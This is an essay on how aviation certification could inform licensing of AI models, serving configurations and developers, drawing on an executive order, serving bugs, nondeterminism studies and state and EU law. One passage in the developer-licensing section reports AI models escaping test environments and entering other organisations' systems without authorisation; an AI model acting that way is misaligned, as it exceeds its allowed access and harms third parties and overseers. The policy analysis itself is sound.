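An aircraft's operating limits are mostly physical, such as speed, weight and altitude, and seldom depend on the purpose of the flight. An airline can use a 737 to take tourists to Florida or a football team to an away game, and the same limits apply. Aviation can already approve machines for fairly open-ended uses because a few measurable quantities cover nearly all of those uses. Engineers test the aircraft near its limits and rely on well-understood physics for the conditions in between, and instruments warn the crew when they approach a limit.

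A model has no such short list of quantities. A user can type anything, and a small change in wording may get an answer that the original request did not. Researchers find new ways around models' safeguards every month, according to Salvador. Testers can't try the most extreme requests and assume the rest are safe, because they have no reliable way to tell which requests are extreme.

Salvador replaces the operating envelope with the deployment environment, meaning who can use the model and how they access it. He compares kinds of deployment to aviation's categories of aircraft. A model that only a developer's trusted employees use might face fewer requirements on bias than a public chatbot. A regulator can enforce these limits because it can find out whether a company offers a model to the public or lets customers fine-tune it. Heron's card might allow access through the developer's website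 but prohibit connecting the model to outside computer systems.

These limits still leave the public free to ask Heron about anything. The card could also forbid help with hacking, but enforcing that would depend on the model and its filters reliably recognising such requests, and whether they can is in doubt. The comparison with an operating envelope therefore works fairly well for a narrow product with known users and a few fixed tools, such as an insurer's claims assistant, but poorly for a general assistant. For a general assistant, the regulator has to pay more attention to the worst the model can do, which the U.S. government has also tried to measure.

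### Executive Order 14409

The closest American practice to model approval comes from Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. The agencies also had to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive networks, decides which models qualify.

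The rest of the process is voluntary for developers. A developer can ask whether a model it is working on qualifies. It can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", which it and the government choose together. These partners get the model early, partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. Under Section 3(c), nothing in that part of the order authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

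| | FAA type certificate | Salvador's scheme | Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How it starts | Manufacturer applies | Developer reports a planned training run above 10^26 operations | Developer may ask whether its model qualifies |
| Requirements | Published standards and special conditions | Standard code and special conditions | Classified benchmarks and threshold |
| Evidence | Manufacturer tests and the FAA verifies | Developer tests and the regulator repeats a sample | Government has access for up to 30 days |
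| Result | Certificate with operating limits | Deployment card with conditions | Designation as a covered frontier model |
| Going ahead without approval | No ordinary airworthiness certificate, so no airline service | Illegal | Legal under the order |

The order's benchmarks cover much less than a certification basis would. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not meet the order's test. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says the order stops short of formal licensing. It warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow, or if the review is too short to find the risks.

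Another criticism is that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside check. Mingyan Liu raises this objection in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) and proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, act as independent assessors while the agencies keep the final decision. The FAA also writes standards and judges compliance with them, so combining the two jobs isn't necessarily a mistake. But anyone can read the FAA's standards and argue that the agency has misapplied them. Almost no one can do that with classified benchmarks, which strengthens the case for an independent assessor.

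### Is it licensing in practice?

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. The controls barred foreigners from using the models, which in effect forced Anthropic to withdraw them from the market. Later that month, the White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the U.S. government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

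OpenAI complied but said it preferred not to release models this way. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested GPT-5.6, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cited a source who said on 7 July that the administration had cleared the company to launch the model broadly. A White House official disputed this, saying "No such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models.

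The agencies finished the voluntary framework in early August, and the White House decided not to publish it. The order classified the benchmarks and threshold but not the framework. In Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), an official said that the framework being unclassified did not mean the government would "broadcast" it to everyone. On 4 August, White House staff went through the document with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that those at the meeting agreed to the arrangement.

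Outsiders know of the framework's contents from people briefed on the meetings, who spoke to Axios for another *Scoop* (2026). They said that the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define the last two terms. The order, by contrast, refers only to cyber capabilities and makes no exception for open models. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reported the exemption for open models.

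During the 30-day review, a developer would have to limit its own employees' access to the model, store it in a high-security environment and keep detailed logs of who used it. These measures would help address the covert internal use that worries Salvador. But officials encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to public release, whereas Salvador wants the regulator involved before training starts.

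Companies that weren't invited to the meeting did not know what was in the framework, according to Axios. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that a coalition from the left and right wanted the White House to publish the framework, and that open-source developers had largely missed the preview. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026).

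Critics of different political leanings have concluded that the system is in effect a licensing regime. *What Should Be Done*, a blog post from the technology think tank Foundation for American Innovation, made this argument on 26 June 2026, after the restrictions on Fable and GPT-5.6. Adam Conner makes it at greater length in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He accepts that no single step amounts to licensing, but argues that after the government had forced Anthropic's models off the market, no developer could treat the government's next request as optional. He wants Congress to give the president a clear but temporary power to restrict a model, subject to disclosure and review by the courts.

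Conner's account of the pressure is convincing. OpenAI agreed to a limited release it did not want, two weeks after its main competitor lost access to the market. But the White House is right about the order itself, under which a developer can lawfully release a model the government has never seen. The government imposed the export controls under powers it would have had without the order. Two interventions in one month also don't show that every new frontier model needs permission.

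"Licensing" is a misleading name for this system in another way, because a licence also protects the company that holds it. The FAA must certify a design that meets its standards, and the holder can appeal if the agency later revokes the certificate. The order gives developers no comparable protection. A developer can do everything officials ask for the full 30 days and still have no document entitling it to release the model and no formal refusal to challenge.

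## If copies are perfect, what is left for production and airworthiness certificates to check?

Suppose a regulator approves Heron, the fictional model that went through Salvador's gates, and its developer starts running 10,000 copies. An aircraft manufacturer with a newly approved design would still need a production certificate for its factory and an airworthiness certificate for each aircraft, because two aircraft built from the same drawings can differ. Model weights alone need neither certificate, since copies of a file can be identical. But people use a running service, and two services with identical weights can behave quite differently.

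### What the two certificates do in a factory

Physical units vary because materials, tools and workers do. One batch of metal may be weaker than the last, or a drill bit may wear down. To get a production certificate, a manufacturer must describe in writing a quality system that ensures each aircraft matches the approved design and is safe to fly. The eCFR lists 15 sets of procedures for this system. Some control drawings and suppliers' parts. Others cover the calibration of measuring equipment, internal audits and reports of failures in service. The manufacturer must keep nonconforming parts away from good ones and make discarded parts unusable. It must also flight-test every aircraft it assembles.

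A conformity inspection compares an actual part or aircraft with its drawings and specifications. The manufacturer inspects the prototype first, and nobody may then alter it before the FAA tests it unless the agency agrees. Later aircraft must also match their drawings and specifications. A manufacturer that doesn't yet have a production certificate must flight-test each new aircraft to confirm, among other things, that it has the same range and degree of control as the prototype.

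Inspectors don't have to examine every part. FAA's *AC 21-1A* (1971), an advisory circular on production, discussed accepting parts in lots by statistical sampling. The FAA expected some defects to remain in accepted lots, but the manufacturer had to ensure that they would not make the finished product unsafe.

A production certificate largely replaces FAA inspection of each aircraft with approval of the manufacturer's production process. Under the eCFR's *Airworthiness Certificates*, a new aircraft built under a production certificate qualifies for its own airworthiness certificate "without further showing", although the FAA may still inspect it. A manufacturer can also build under the type certificate alone, normally for up to six months. During that time, it must sign a statement of conformity for each aircraft, and the FAA must inspect each one.

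The airworthiness certificate then stays in force only as long as the owner maintains and alters the aircraft according to the rules.

### Why AI might need neither

The argument for dropping both certificates goes as follows:

1. Production and airworthiness certificates catch units that depart from an approved design. Flaws in the design itself are the concern of the type certificate.
2. For an AI model, the approved design is the final set of weights, which is a computer file.
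3. A computer can copy that file exactly, and anyone can confirm that the copy is exact.
4. A copy that fails this test is a different file, which the regulator never approved.
5. Every approved unit is therefore identical to the one the regulator tested, and inspecting more of them would reveal nothing new.

The confirmation in step 3 uses a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file. SHA-256, a common method, produces 64 characters however large the file is. Changing a single bit in a file of several hundred gigabytes gives a completely different string, and making a different file with the same string is infeasible in practice. A technician can therefore check whether two models are the same by comparing their hashes, which is a better test than any aircraft inspector has.

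Plenty can go wrong in a training run, but it is a poor match for a factory because a factory makes many units of one design, whereas repeating a training run normally produces different weights. Even two runs that start from the same random numbers can produce different weights, because computers round their sums and the rounding depends on the order of addition. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) identifies a common training step in which that order can depend on which part of a chip finishes first.

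Engineers can remove this variation if they accept some loss of speed. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes doing so for reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards good answers. But a perfectly repeated run would only produce an expensive copy of the file the developer already had, and a run that came out differently would produce a new design, which needs its own approval.

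The training run therefore creates the design and the first unit together. If an engineer feeds it corrupted data, the damage will be in the weights that the regulator tests and in every copy. The weights have no separate drawings that the file could fail to match. A regulator might still want to license the developer for how it manages training, but that would be a judgement about the organisation.

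The argument seems right but incomplete. A certificate for each copy of the weights would be pointless, and a line of code that checks the hash whenever a server loads the file could replace it.

### One flaw in 10,000 copies

Perfect copying also changes how risk is spread. If a factory builds 10,000 units, each with an independent 1-in-10,000 chance of a dangerous defect, the expected number of bad units is one. If a developer runs 10,000 copies of a model that has a 1-in-10,000 chance of a dangerous flaw, the expected number is also one, but either all the copies have the flaw or none do.

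| | Independent defects | Shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of bad units | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of no bad units | 36.8% | 99.99% |
| Chance of exactly one | 36.8% | 0 |
| Chance of ten or more | About 1 in 9 million | 1 in 10,000 |
| Chance that all 10,000 are bad | Practically 0 | 1 in 10,000 |

The 36.8 percent is the chance that none of the factory's units is defective, which is 0.9999 to the power of 10,000. The factory will probably ship at least one bad unit, but almost certainly fewer than ten. The developer will almost certainly ship no bad copies, but if one copy is bad, all 10,000 are.

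Perfect copying makes testing before release far more valuable, because a month spent testing one copy of a model covers all of them. A month spent testing one aircraft reveals little about a loose bolt in the next. A failure caused by the weights also makes every copy suspect, whereas an airline that finds a loose bolt caused a failure might repair one aircraft and inspect the others. A second copy of the same model is not much use as a check on the first, because it has the same blind spots.

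Perfect copies either all have a flaw or all lack it, but the harm depends on how often users trigger it. If 10,000 copies each handle 1,000 conversations a day, a flaw that appears in one conversation in a million will appear about ten times a day, in different places, and those failures could easily look like unrelated accidents.

Aircraft can share flaws too, as the two 737 MAX 8 crashes showed, and a factory can install bolts from the same bad batch in fifty aircraft. Model weights are unusual because perfect copies have no independent variation, so all of the risk comes from flaws they share.

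### Aviation already has perfect copies

Aircraft have carried software for decades, and software copies as perfectly as weights do. The FAA approves software as part of the aircraft's design but still uses conformity inspections. *Order 8110.49A* (2018), which guides FAA staff in applying the industry's standard for airborne software, describes one conformity inspection for the software and another for its installation.

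L3's maintenance manual for a cockpit voice recorder, *FA2100 CVR*, describes a similar check in the workshop. After loading new software, the technician compares its part number and checksum with those on the manufacturer's disc. A checksum is similar to a hash but simpler. It catches accidental errors, but someone tampering with the file might be able to reproduce it. A match shows that the recorder has the right software. To establish that the recorder works, the technician then looks for recorded faults and performs a full test before returning it to service.

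When an airline applies for its certificate, FAA inspectors also check each aircraft's configuration. According to FAA's *Aircraft Conformity*, they verify that the aircraft conforms to its type design and suits the airline's approved operations. An aircraft could conform to its type design and still fail the inspection because it lacks equipment that the airline's routes require.

The argument for dropping the certificates treats the weights as the whole design, and that is where it fails. Its second step leaves out everything that turns the file into a service:

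- **Numerical precision.** Companies often save memory by quantization, which means storing the weights less precisely. A model with 100 billion weights takes up 200 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 50 at 4 bits. The smaller file has a different hash, although the model may behave almost identically.
- **Hardware and serving code.** Different chips round numbers differently, and the software that runs the model decides how to divide the work among them.
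- **Sampling settings.** A model gives a probability to each possible next fragment of text, or token, and the serving software picks one. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks an unlikely token. At zero, it always takes the most likely.
- **Instructions and filters.** A system prompt, which users usually don't see, tells the model how to behave, and filters screen requests and answers.

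A hash of the weights covers none of the last three. Several companies have published measurements of how much they matter.

### Three faults at Anthropic

In 2025 Anthropic served its Claude models on three kinds of chip, made by Amazon, Nvidia and Google, and said it held them to "strict equivalence standards". Its engineers still found three faults in the service that August and September. Anthropic's account, *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025), attributes all three to the infrastructure around the models.

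The longest-lasting was a routing error. From 5 August, about 0.8 percent of requests to the Sonnet 4 model went to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer documents. A routine change on 29 August in how the company spread its traffic increased that share, which peaked at 16 percent during one hour on 31 August. About 30 percent of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server, and their follow-up messages usually went there too. The error was much rarer on other companies' clouds, peaking at 0.18 percent of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service and less than 0.0004 percent on Google's.

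On 25 August, a wrong setting on the servers that used Google's chips caused another fault. The servers sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so Thai or Chinese characters turned up in answers to English questions. The fault affected three models, one of them until 2 September.

The third fault came from the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for a chip. Parts of the calculation used 16-bit numbers and other parts used 32-bit numbers, so they could rank different tokens as most likely. Sometimes the most likely token dropped out of consideration. An earlier workaround had hidden the bug until late August, when engineers removed the workaround because they thought they had fixed the cause. The bug was very hard to reproduce because the same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and switching on debugging tools could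 change the result.

A hash check would not have caught any of this. Anthropic's ordinary evaluations also missed it, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy controls also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. The company has since added tests for unexpected characters and said it would run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve customers. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes software engineer Mike Hearn, who was struck by an apparent lack of unit tests, which are small automatic checks on individual pieces of code. A factory's quality system is supposed to include equivalent checks.

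Claude Code got worse again in the spring of 2026, although this time nothing was wrong with the servers running the models. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to changes in the product. In March the company lowered the default amount of reasoning to make answers faster. Later that month, a faulty update repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning in some sessions, which made it forgetful. In April engineers added a line to the system prompt limiting the length of answers, which a later test found cut performance on one evaluation by 3 percent. The faulty update had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test.

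The lower reasoning setting changed what customers received, so a regulator that had tested the model at the high setting would want to know about it. Calling the change a defect would be misleading, though, because it was a deliberate choice.

### The same question, 80 answers

Small differences appear even when nothing is broken. Researchers at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, took Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, and set its temperature to zero so that it would not choose tokens at random. They then sent it the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times. They got 80 different answers from the same weights, and the most common answer appeared only 78 times.

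All the answers agreed for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 of them continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace, and the other eight with "New York City". Later tokens depend on earlier ones, so a small difference like this can change the rest of the answer.

The cause was how busy the server was. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each step, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. For example, adding 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracting 10^20 gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost to rounding, while subtracting 10^20 from 10^20 and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the usual software adds numbers in a different order depending on the size of the batch. When two tokens are almost equally likely, this can change which one the model picks.

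The researchers rewrote the software to keep the order fixed, and all 1,000 answers came out identical. But a test job on a smaller model took 42 seconds instead of 26, or 61.5 percent longer. LMSYS later reduced the average slowdown to about 34 percent.

Queens is in New York City, so this variation did no harm, but others may matter more. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found significant differences in models' responses after changes in batch size, number of chips or chip version. The problem was worst in models that reason at length before answering, where a rounding difference near the start can produce a different chain of reasoning and affect accuracy.

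An inspector therefore can't fail a service just because its answer differs from the approved one. Fixing the order of the sums would allow an exact comparison, but only between machines with the same hardware and software versions. Otherwise, the inspector has to compare results over many questions and decide how much difference to accept.

### One model at many companies

Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, has had to make that decision. It published the weights of its Kimi K2 models, and other companies sell access to copies on their own servers. After complaints about uneven quality, Moonshot built a test, described in *K2 Vendor Verifier*, that sends each company 4,000 requests and compares the responses with those from Moonshot's own service.

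The test examines tool calls, the structured commands a model sends to other software, for example to search the web. It uses an F1 score to measure how closely the hosted model matches Moonshot's in which requests lead to a tool call. The score combines the share of the host's calls that Moonshot's service also made with the share of Moonshot's calls that the host also made. The test also measures the percentage of calls in the correct format.

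Moonshot's own service doesn't agree with itself perfectly, because the test runs at a temperature above zero. Repeated runs averaged 84 percent on the first measure and never fell below 82.71 percent, so Moonshot set the acceptable level at 80. These are some of the results for one version of the model on 15 November 2025:

| Host | Agreement on when to call a tool | Tool calls | Correct format |
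|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | Reference | 1,274 | 100% |
| Fireworks | At least 80% | 1,453 | 100% |
| Together | At least 80% | 1,266 | 71.96% |
| Groq | 69.52% | 1,042 | 100% |
| Nebius | 50.60% | 644 | 84.47% |

Groq's calls were all correctly formatted but often came at different times from Moonshot's. Together's timing was closer to Moonshot's, but some of its calls were incorrectly formatted. A single quality score would not have distinguished these two problems.

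The table doesn't show why each host fell short, but vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, an engineer's account of running the model on this widely used open-source serving program, suggests possible reasons. The first attempt produced 218 successful tool calls, compared with 1,286 on Moonshot's service. The program had left out the marker that tells the model to begin its reply, garbled some empty messages, and rejected calls whose labels were slightly unusual. Fixes to the prompt template and related software raised the total to 1,007 without further training the model.

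Another 318 calls still failed. The engineer found that the model sometimes tried to use a tool that had appeared earlier in the conversation but was not available in the current request. Moonshot's service prevents this with a component called the Enforcer, and vLLM had no equivalent. A host could therefore download the right weights, verify the hash and still lack a safeguard that the original service depends on.

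Moonshot competes with these hosts for customers and chose its own service as the standard, so it benefits if they look worse. However, it published half of the test requests and the code for running them, so a host can check the result. The test measures reliability and reveals little about danger. The same method could test whether a host's filters refuse harmful requests as often as the developer's do.

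Moonshot AI released a broader version of the test with its Kimi K2.6 model. Its *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* attributes many of the earlier complaints to wrong sampling settings and reports that differences between Moonshot's own service and other hosts' were "widespread". The new test checks the settings first, then image reading, tool calls, programming and long mathematical problems. It uses long problems because short ones can miss the damage done by quantization. A full run takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight chips each, which is little computing compared with training a model.

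### A conformity check for a running service

These cases suggest that a regulator should certify the configuration of a service rather than each copy. If 5,000 servers have the same chips, software and settings, a fault in that combination will probably affect all of them, and testing them one by one would mostly repeat the same test.

| What to check | How | Example of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Compare the hash with the approved file whenever a server loads it | An altered or damaged file |
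| Settings and safeguards | Compare precision, sampling, prompts and filters with an approved list | A missing Enforcer |
| Each combination of chip and serving software | Run a fixed set of tests and compare the scores with the approved service's | The compiler bug |
| The route that customers use | Send test requests through ordinary accounts | Requests going to the wrong servers |
| Updates | Repeat the relevant tests after each change | The deleted reasoning in Claude Code |

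The tests would have to be fairly large. If a fault affects 0.8 percent of requests and is obvious each time, an inspector needs 373 test requests for a 95 percent chance of seeing it. If it affects 16 percent, 18 requests are enough. Each request should start a new conversation, because follow-up messages tended to go to the same server in Anthropic's routing error. Test requests also avoid the privacy problem, since they contain no real user's conversation.

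A slight loss of quality is harder to detect than a stray Thai character. If the approved service solves 80 percent of tasks and another solves 77 percent, an inspector would need to run roughly 2,900 tasks on each to have an 80 percent chance of noticing the difference. Safety conditions can be just as hard to check. Heron's approval allows it to complete no more than 1 in 1,000 harmful test tasks. A host would have to run about 3,000 such tasks, with its own version completing none of them, to show with 95 percent confidence that the version meets this condition.

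No regulator could run all of these tests itself after every change to a system prompt, but it could approve a company's procedure for testing and releasing updates, and then make unannounced checks. The FAA does something similar with production certificates. It approves the factory's quality system, lets new aircraft through without fully inspecting each one, and keeps the right to inspect any of them. The certificate holder must also tell the FAA immediately about any change to its quality system that may affect conformity. A similar duty would suit an AI company that, for example, replaced its evaluations. Anthropic now says it will run a broad set of evaluations for every change to Claude Code's system prompt and will introduce riskier changes gradually. Those are sensible procedures for a quality system, but no outside body approves them.

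The certificate would belong to whoever runs the service. That may be the developer, a cloud provider or, if the developer has published the weights, a company it has never dealt with. An outsider can't calculate the hash of a file on somebody else's server, so the regulator would need access to the machines. It would also need test accounts that the company couldn't recognise. Otherwise the company could serve a different model during tests, much as Volkswagen's cars detected laboratory tests and lowered their emissions to pass.

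Penalties would need a different unit from aviation's. Under Title 49 of the U.S. Code, a manufacturer that knowingly presents a nonconforming aircraft for its first airworthiness certificate can be fined up to $1,000,000 per aircraft. A fine per copy of a model would make little sense, because the same wrong setting might reach one server or 10,000 depending on how busy the service was. Daily fines would work better. The bill that Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in 2025 would impose them on developers that deploy a model outside the federal evaluation programme.

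## Should the developer be licensed as well as the model?

A training run produces a model's design and its first copy together, so an AI developer has no production line for a production certificate to cover. But a production certificate is also a judgement about a company, and a regulator could similarly judge whether a developer is fit to train, guard and test powerful models.

### How aviation approves a company

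An applicant for a production certificate must describe both its organisation and its procedures to the FAA. The description must explain who is responsible for quality and how they relate to management. It must also name an accountable manager with authority over all production under the certificate.

The production certificate covers only the models that the FAA lists in an attached production limitation record, and the company must ask the FAA to add any others. The FAA can also pressure a manufacturer without suspending its certificate. After a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in January 2024, the FAA capped Boeing's production of the 737 MAX at 38 a month until October 2025.

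American law has no certificate for aircraft designers. Anyone may apply for a type certificate, and the FAA judges the design. The European Union also judges the designer, so a company that wants the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, to certify an airliner must normally hold a design organisation approval. To get one, it must show that engineers who did not do the original work check each demonstration that the design meets the rules. An independent internal group must also monitor whether everyone follows the company's procedures.

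The approval specifies what kinds of design work the company may do. It also brings privileges, such as approving minor design changes without asking EASA each time. The company's record partly determines how closely EASA checks a project. For factories, Europe has a separate production organisation approval, which resembles the American certificate. A manufacturer that did not design the aircraft needs an arrangement to coordinate with the company that did.

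The FAA also relies on companies by delegating some of its own work to them. It can authorise a unit of a manufacturer's employees to find that parts of a design comply with the rules. The company pays these employees, but they act for the FAA when they approve a test or a drawing. This saves the agency from employing a specialist in everything, but it creates an obvious conflict of interest. On the 737 MAX, the FAA delegated approval of a key safety assessment for the flight controls to Boeing's own unit. Congress has since required the FAA to approve the members of such units and banned supervisors from interfering with their work.

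Europe's design organisation approval is the best template for a developer's licence, because a frontier developer is mainly a design organisation. An inspector would want to know three things that can't be learned from a model's weights: who can copy them, who can start a large training run, and whether the staff who test a model can delay its release.

### The case for regulating the company

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, argues that frontier AI law should cover large developers, not particular models or uses. It is mainly about which companies the law should reach, and it does not call for licences. Those companies' duties could be as light as publishing information or as heavy as those on nuclear power plants, which need an operating licence for each site.

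Some of the risks they describe have little to do with any model's properties. A developer might guard a valuable training method so badly that a foreign government steals it and builds its own powerful models. It might hire someone who sabotages its safety systems, or quietly abolish the committee responsible for preventing such failures. Two models can also be more dangerous together than apart. For example, a developer might have a highly capable agent that lacks secret information about biological weapons and a much weaker model that contains it. A regulator testing each model separately could miss the danger of the developer using both.

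Other risks arise before release. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists recent accidents during testing. Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. Meta and OpenAI disclosed that their models had also reached beyond their test environments. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about security months before one such incident, a hack of the AI company Hugging Face.

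A regulator that examines only finished models can do nothing about accidents like these. Salvador's scheme does better because it requires a developer to describe its security measures before each training run. But the developer would have to describe much the same security team every time, and nobody would necessarily inspect that team between applications.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that thresholds based on models go out of date too quickly. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A late amendment also required that the training compute cost at least $100 million. That same month, OpenAI released o1, which it had trained to reason at length before answering. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at mathematics and programming but almost certainly fell below the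 threshold. Models like these also improve when they spend longer reasoning about a question, and a count of training operations doesn't measure that improvement.

Even the number of operations used to train a model is open to argument. Suppose a developer uses 0.9 × 10^26 operations to train a model and another 0.2 × 10^26 to generate artificial training data for it. The model is over the threshold only if the second figure counts. Lawmakers would also have to decide how to treat failed training runs and models that keep learning after release. Caputo (2025) notes that tracking the resources behind ever-larger training runs helped regulators focus on big companies, which can best bear the cost of regulation, but that there are signs this way of improving models is coming to an end.

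Microsoft hoped to avoid the problem by moving to a threshold based on capabilities. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that if finding a dangerous capability brings a developer under regulation, the developer has a reason not to look for one. This is a serious difficulty as long as the public depends on developers to investigate their own models.

They suggest covering any company that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development last year, or plans to spend that much this year. Legislators can follow a company's spending more easily than its training methods. The threshold would still need revising, since rising costs would bring in more companies and better algorithms would let some capable ones stay below it.

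The paper compares AI with banking, where a failure in a firm's processes can suddenly make a safe product dangerous, and contrasts both with medicines, which regulators approve one at a time. "There is no such thing as a safe model per se", it concludes. The contrast is slightly overstated, because drug companies must also follow rules on how they run their factories, and inspectors visit to check. Regulators in both medicine and aviation oversee the company as well as the product, which is a better precedent for AI than regulating only one.

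### What a company licence would miss

A licensed developer can still produce a dangerous model. Heron's fictional developer could have had excellent security, independent testers and an attentive board, and Heron would still have been much better at hacking than anyone forecast. Nothing in the company's procedures would have revealed this, so someone had to test the model.

AI regulation should require approval of both the developer and the model, as aviation does. A developer's licence could list the models the developer may deploy, much like aviation's production limitation record, and each new model would have to pass its own tests before being added. A developer with a good track record could face lighter checks on minor changes, as can happen in European aviation. But that record shouldn't exempt a new frontier model from testing, because past competence is weak evidence about abilities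 that no earlier model had.

A company licence could also protect incumbents. OpenAI can show a regulator years of safety reports, whereas a new company has no record and must pay for a security team before it earns anything. A threshold of $1 billion would spare most startups, but it would not help a well-funded newcomer that needed a licence before training its first large model. Aviation partly solves this problem by letting a new manufacturer build for six months without a production certificate, under closer inspection. An AI regulator could similarly give a newcomer with no record a provisional licence and watch its first training run more closely, though this would cost the regulator more.

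A threshold high enough to spare startups is more likely to miss a dangerous one. A company spending $300 million might copy the leaders' methods and produce a model that helps people make biological weapons. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no "very good answer" to the spread of such models, but they argue that frontier companies would still pose distinctive risks and need their own rules. They also mention a mixed test, which could cover a company based on either its spending or the compute used for one of its models. That would catch some newcomers but bring back the difficulties of counting compute.

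Deliberate evasion is less of a worry. A developer spending $1.2 billion could split the work among three subsidiaries at $400 million each, but banking regulators already have tests for companies under common control. With so few companies at the frontier, the split would also be easy to notice.

### What the law already requires of developers

California's SB 53, which Newsom signed a year after vetoing SB 1047, uses both kinds of threshold. A company that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations is a frontier developer. If it and its affiliates together also have annual revenue above $500 million, it is a large frontier developer and has heavier duties.

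California requires every frontier developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Large frontier developers must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. All frontier developers must report serious safety incidents to the state's emergency office, normally within 15 days.

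The law also covers risks that arise inside the company. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model's "development, storage, use, or deployment" will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage (Emerging Technology Observatory, *California SB 53*, 2025). Large developers must regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of the risks from using models internally.

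New York has moved towards the same approach. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that the state's RAISE Act originally covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million in compute to train. The final version, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, follows California's definition of a covered model. National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) says lawmakers agreed to replace the cost test with a $500 million revenue test. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

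Under the final Act, developers must file disclosures, publish risk management documents and report safety incidents, and the largest must follow the frameworks they publish, according to Davis Polk. The state's financial regulator can also write and enforce further rules (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). It could therefore require more than developers have promised, which potentially makes it the closest thing in American law to an FAA for AI developers.

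Revenue is an odd measure of how dangerous a developer might be. A laboratory with billions from investors but no revenue yet could train the most capable model in the world and still avoid the heavier duties in both states. Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposed spending test would cover it.

The EU's AI Act starts from the model, applying its strictest duties for general-purpose AI to models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced ones. The law presumes that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The Center for Data Innovation points out that the European Commission can amend the Act's thresholds as algorithms and hardware improve, while California's law requires only an annual reassessment.

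A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the European threshold, or of learning that it will. It must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and then assess and reduce any risks serious enough to affect the whole EU. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model and the computers that hold it. Companies that only deploy AI have different duties.

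| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers training a model with more than 10^26 operations | Developers of models that meet California's definition | Developers of the most capable models, presumed above 10^25 operations |
| Who has heavier duties | Those with revenue above $500 million | Those with revenue above $500 million | All of them |
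| Main duties | Publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents | Publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents, file disclosures | Test models, reduce risks, report incidents, maintain security |
| Permission to operate as a developer | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Permission to release a model | Not required | Not required | Not required |

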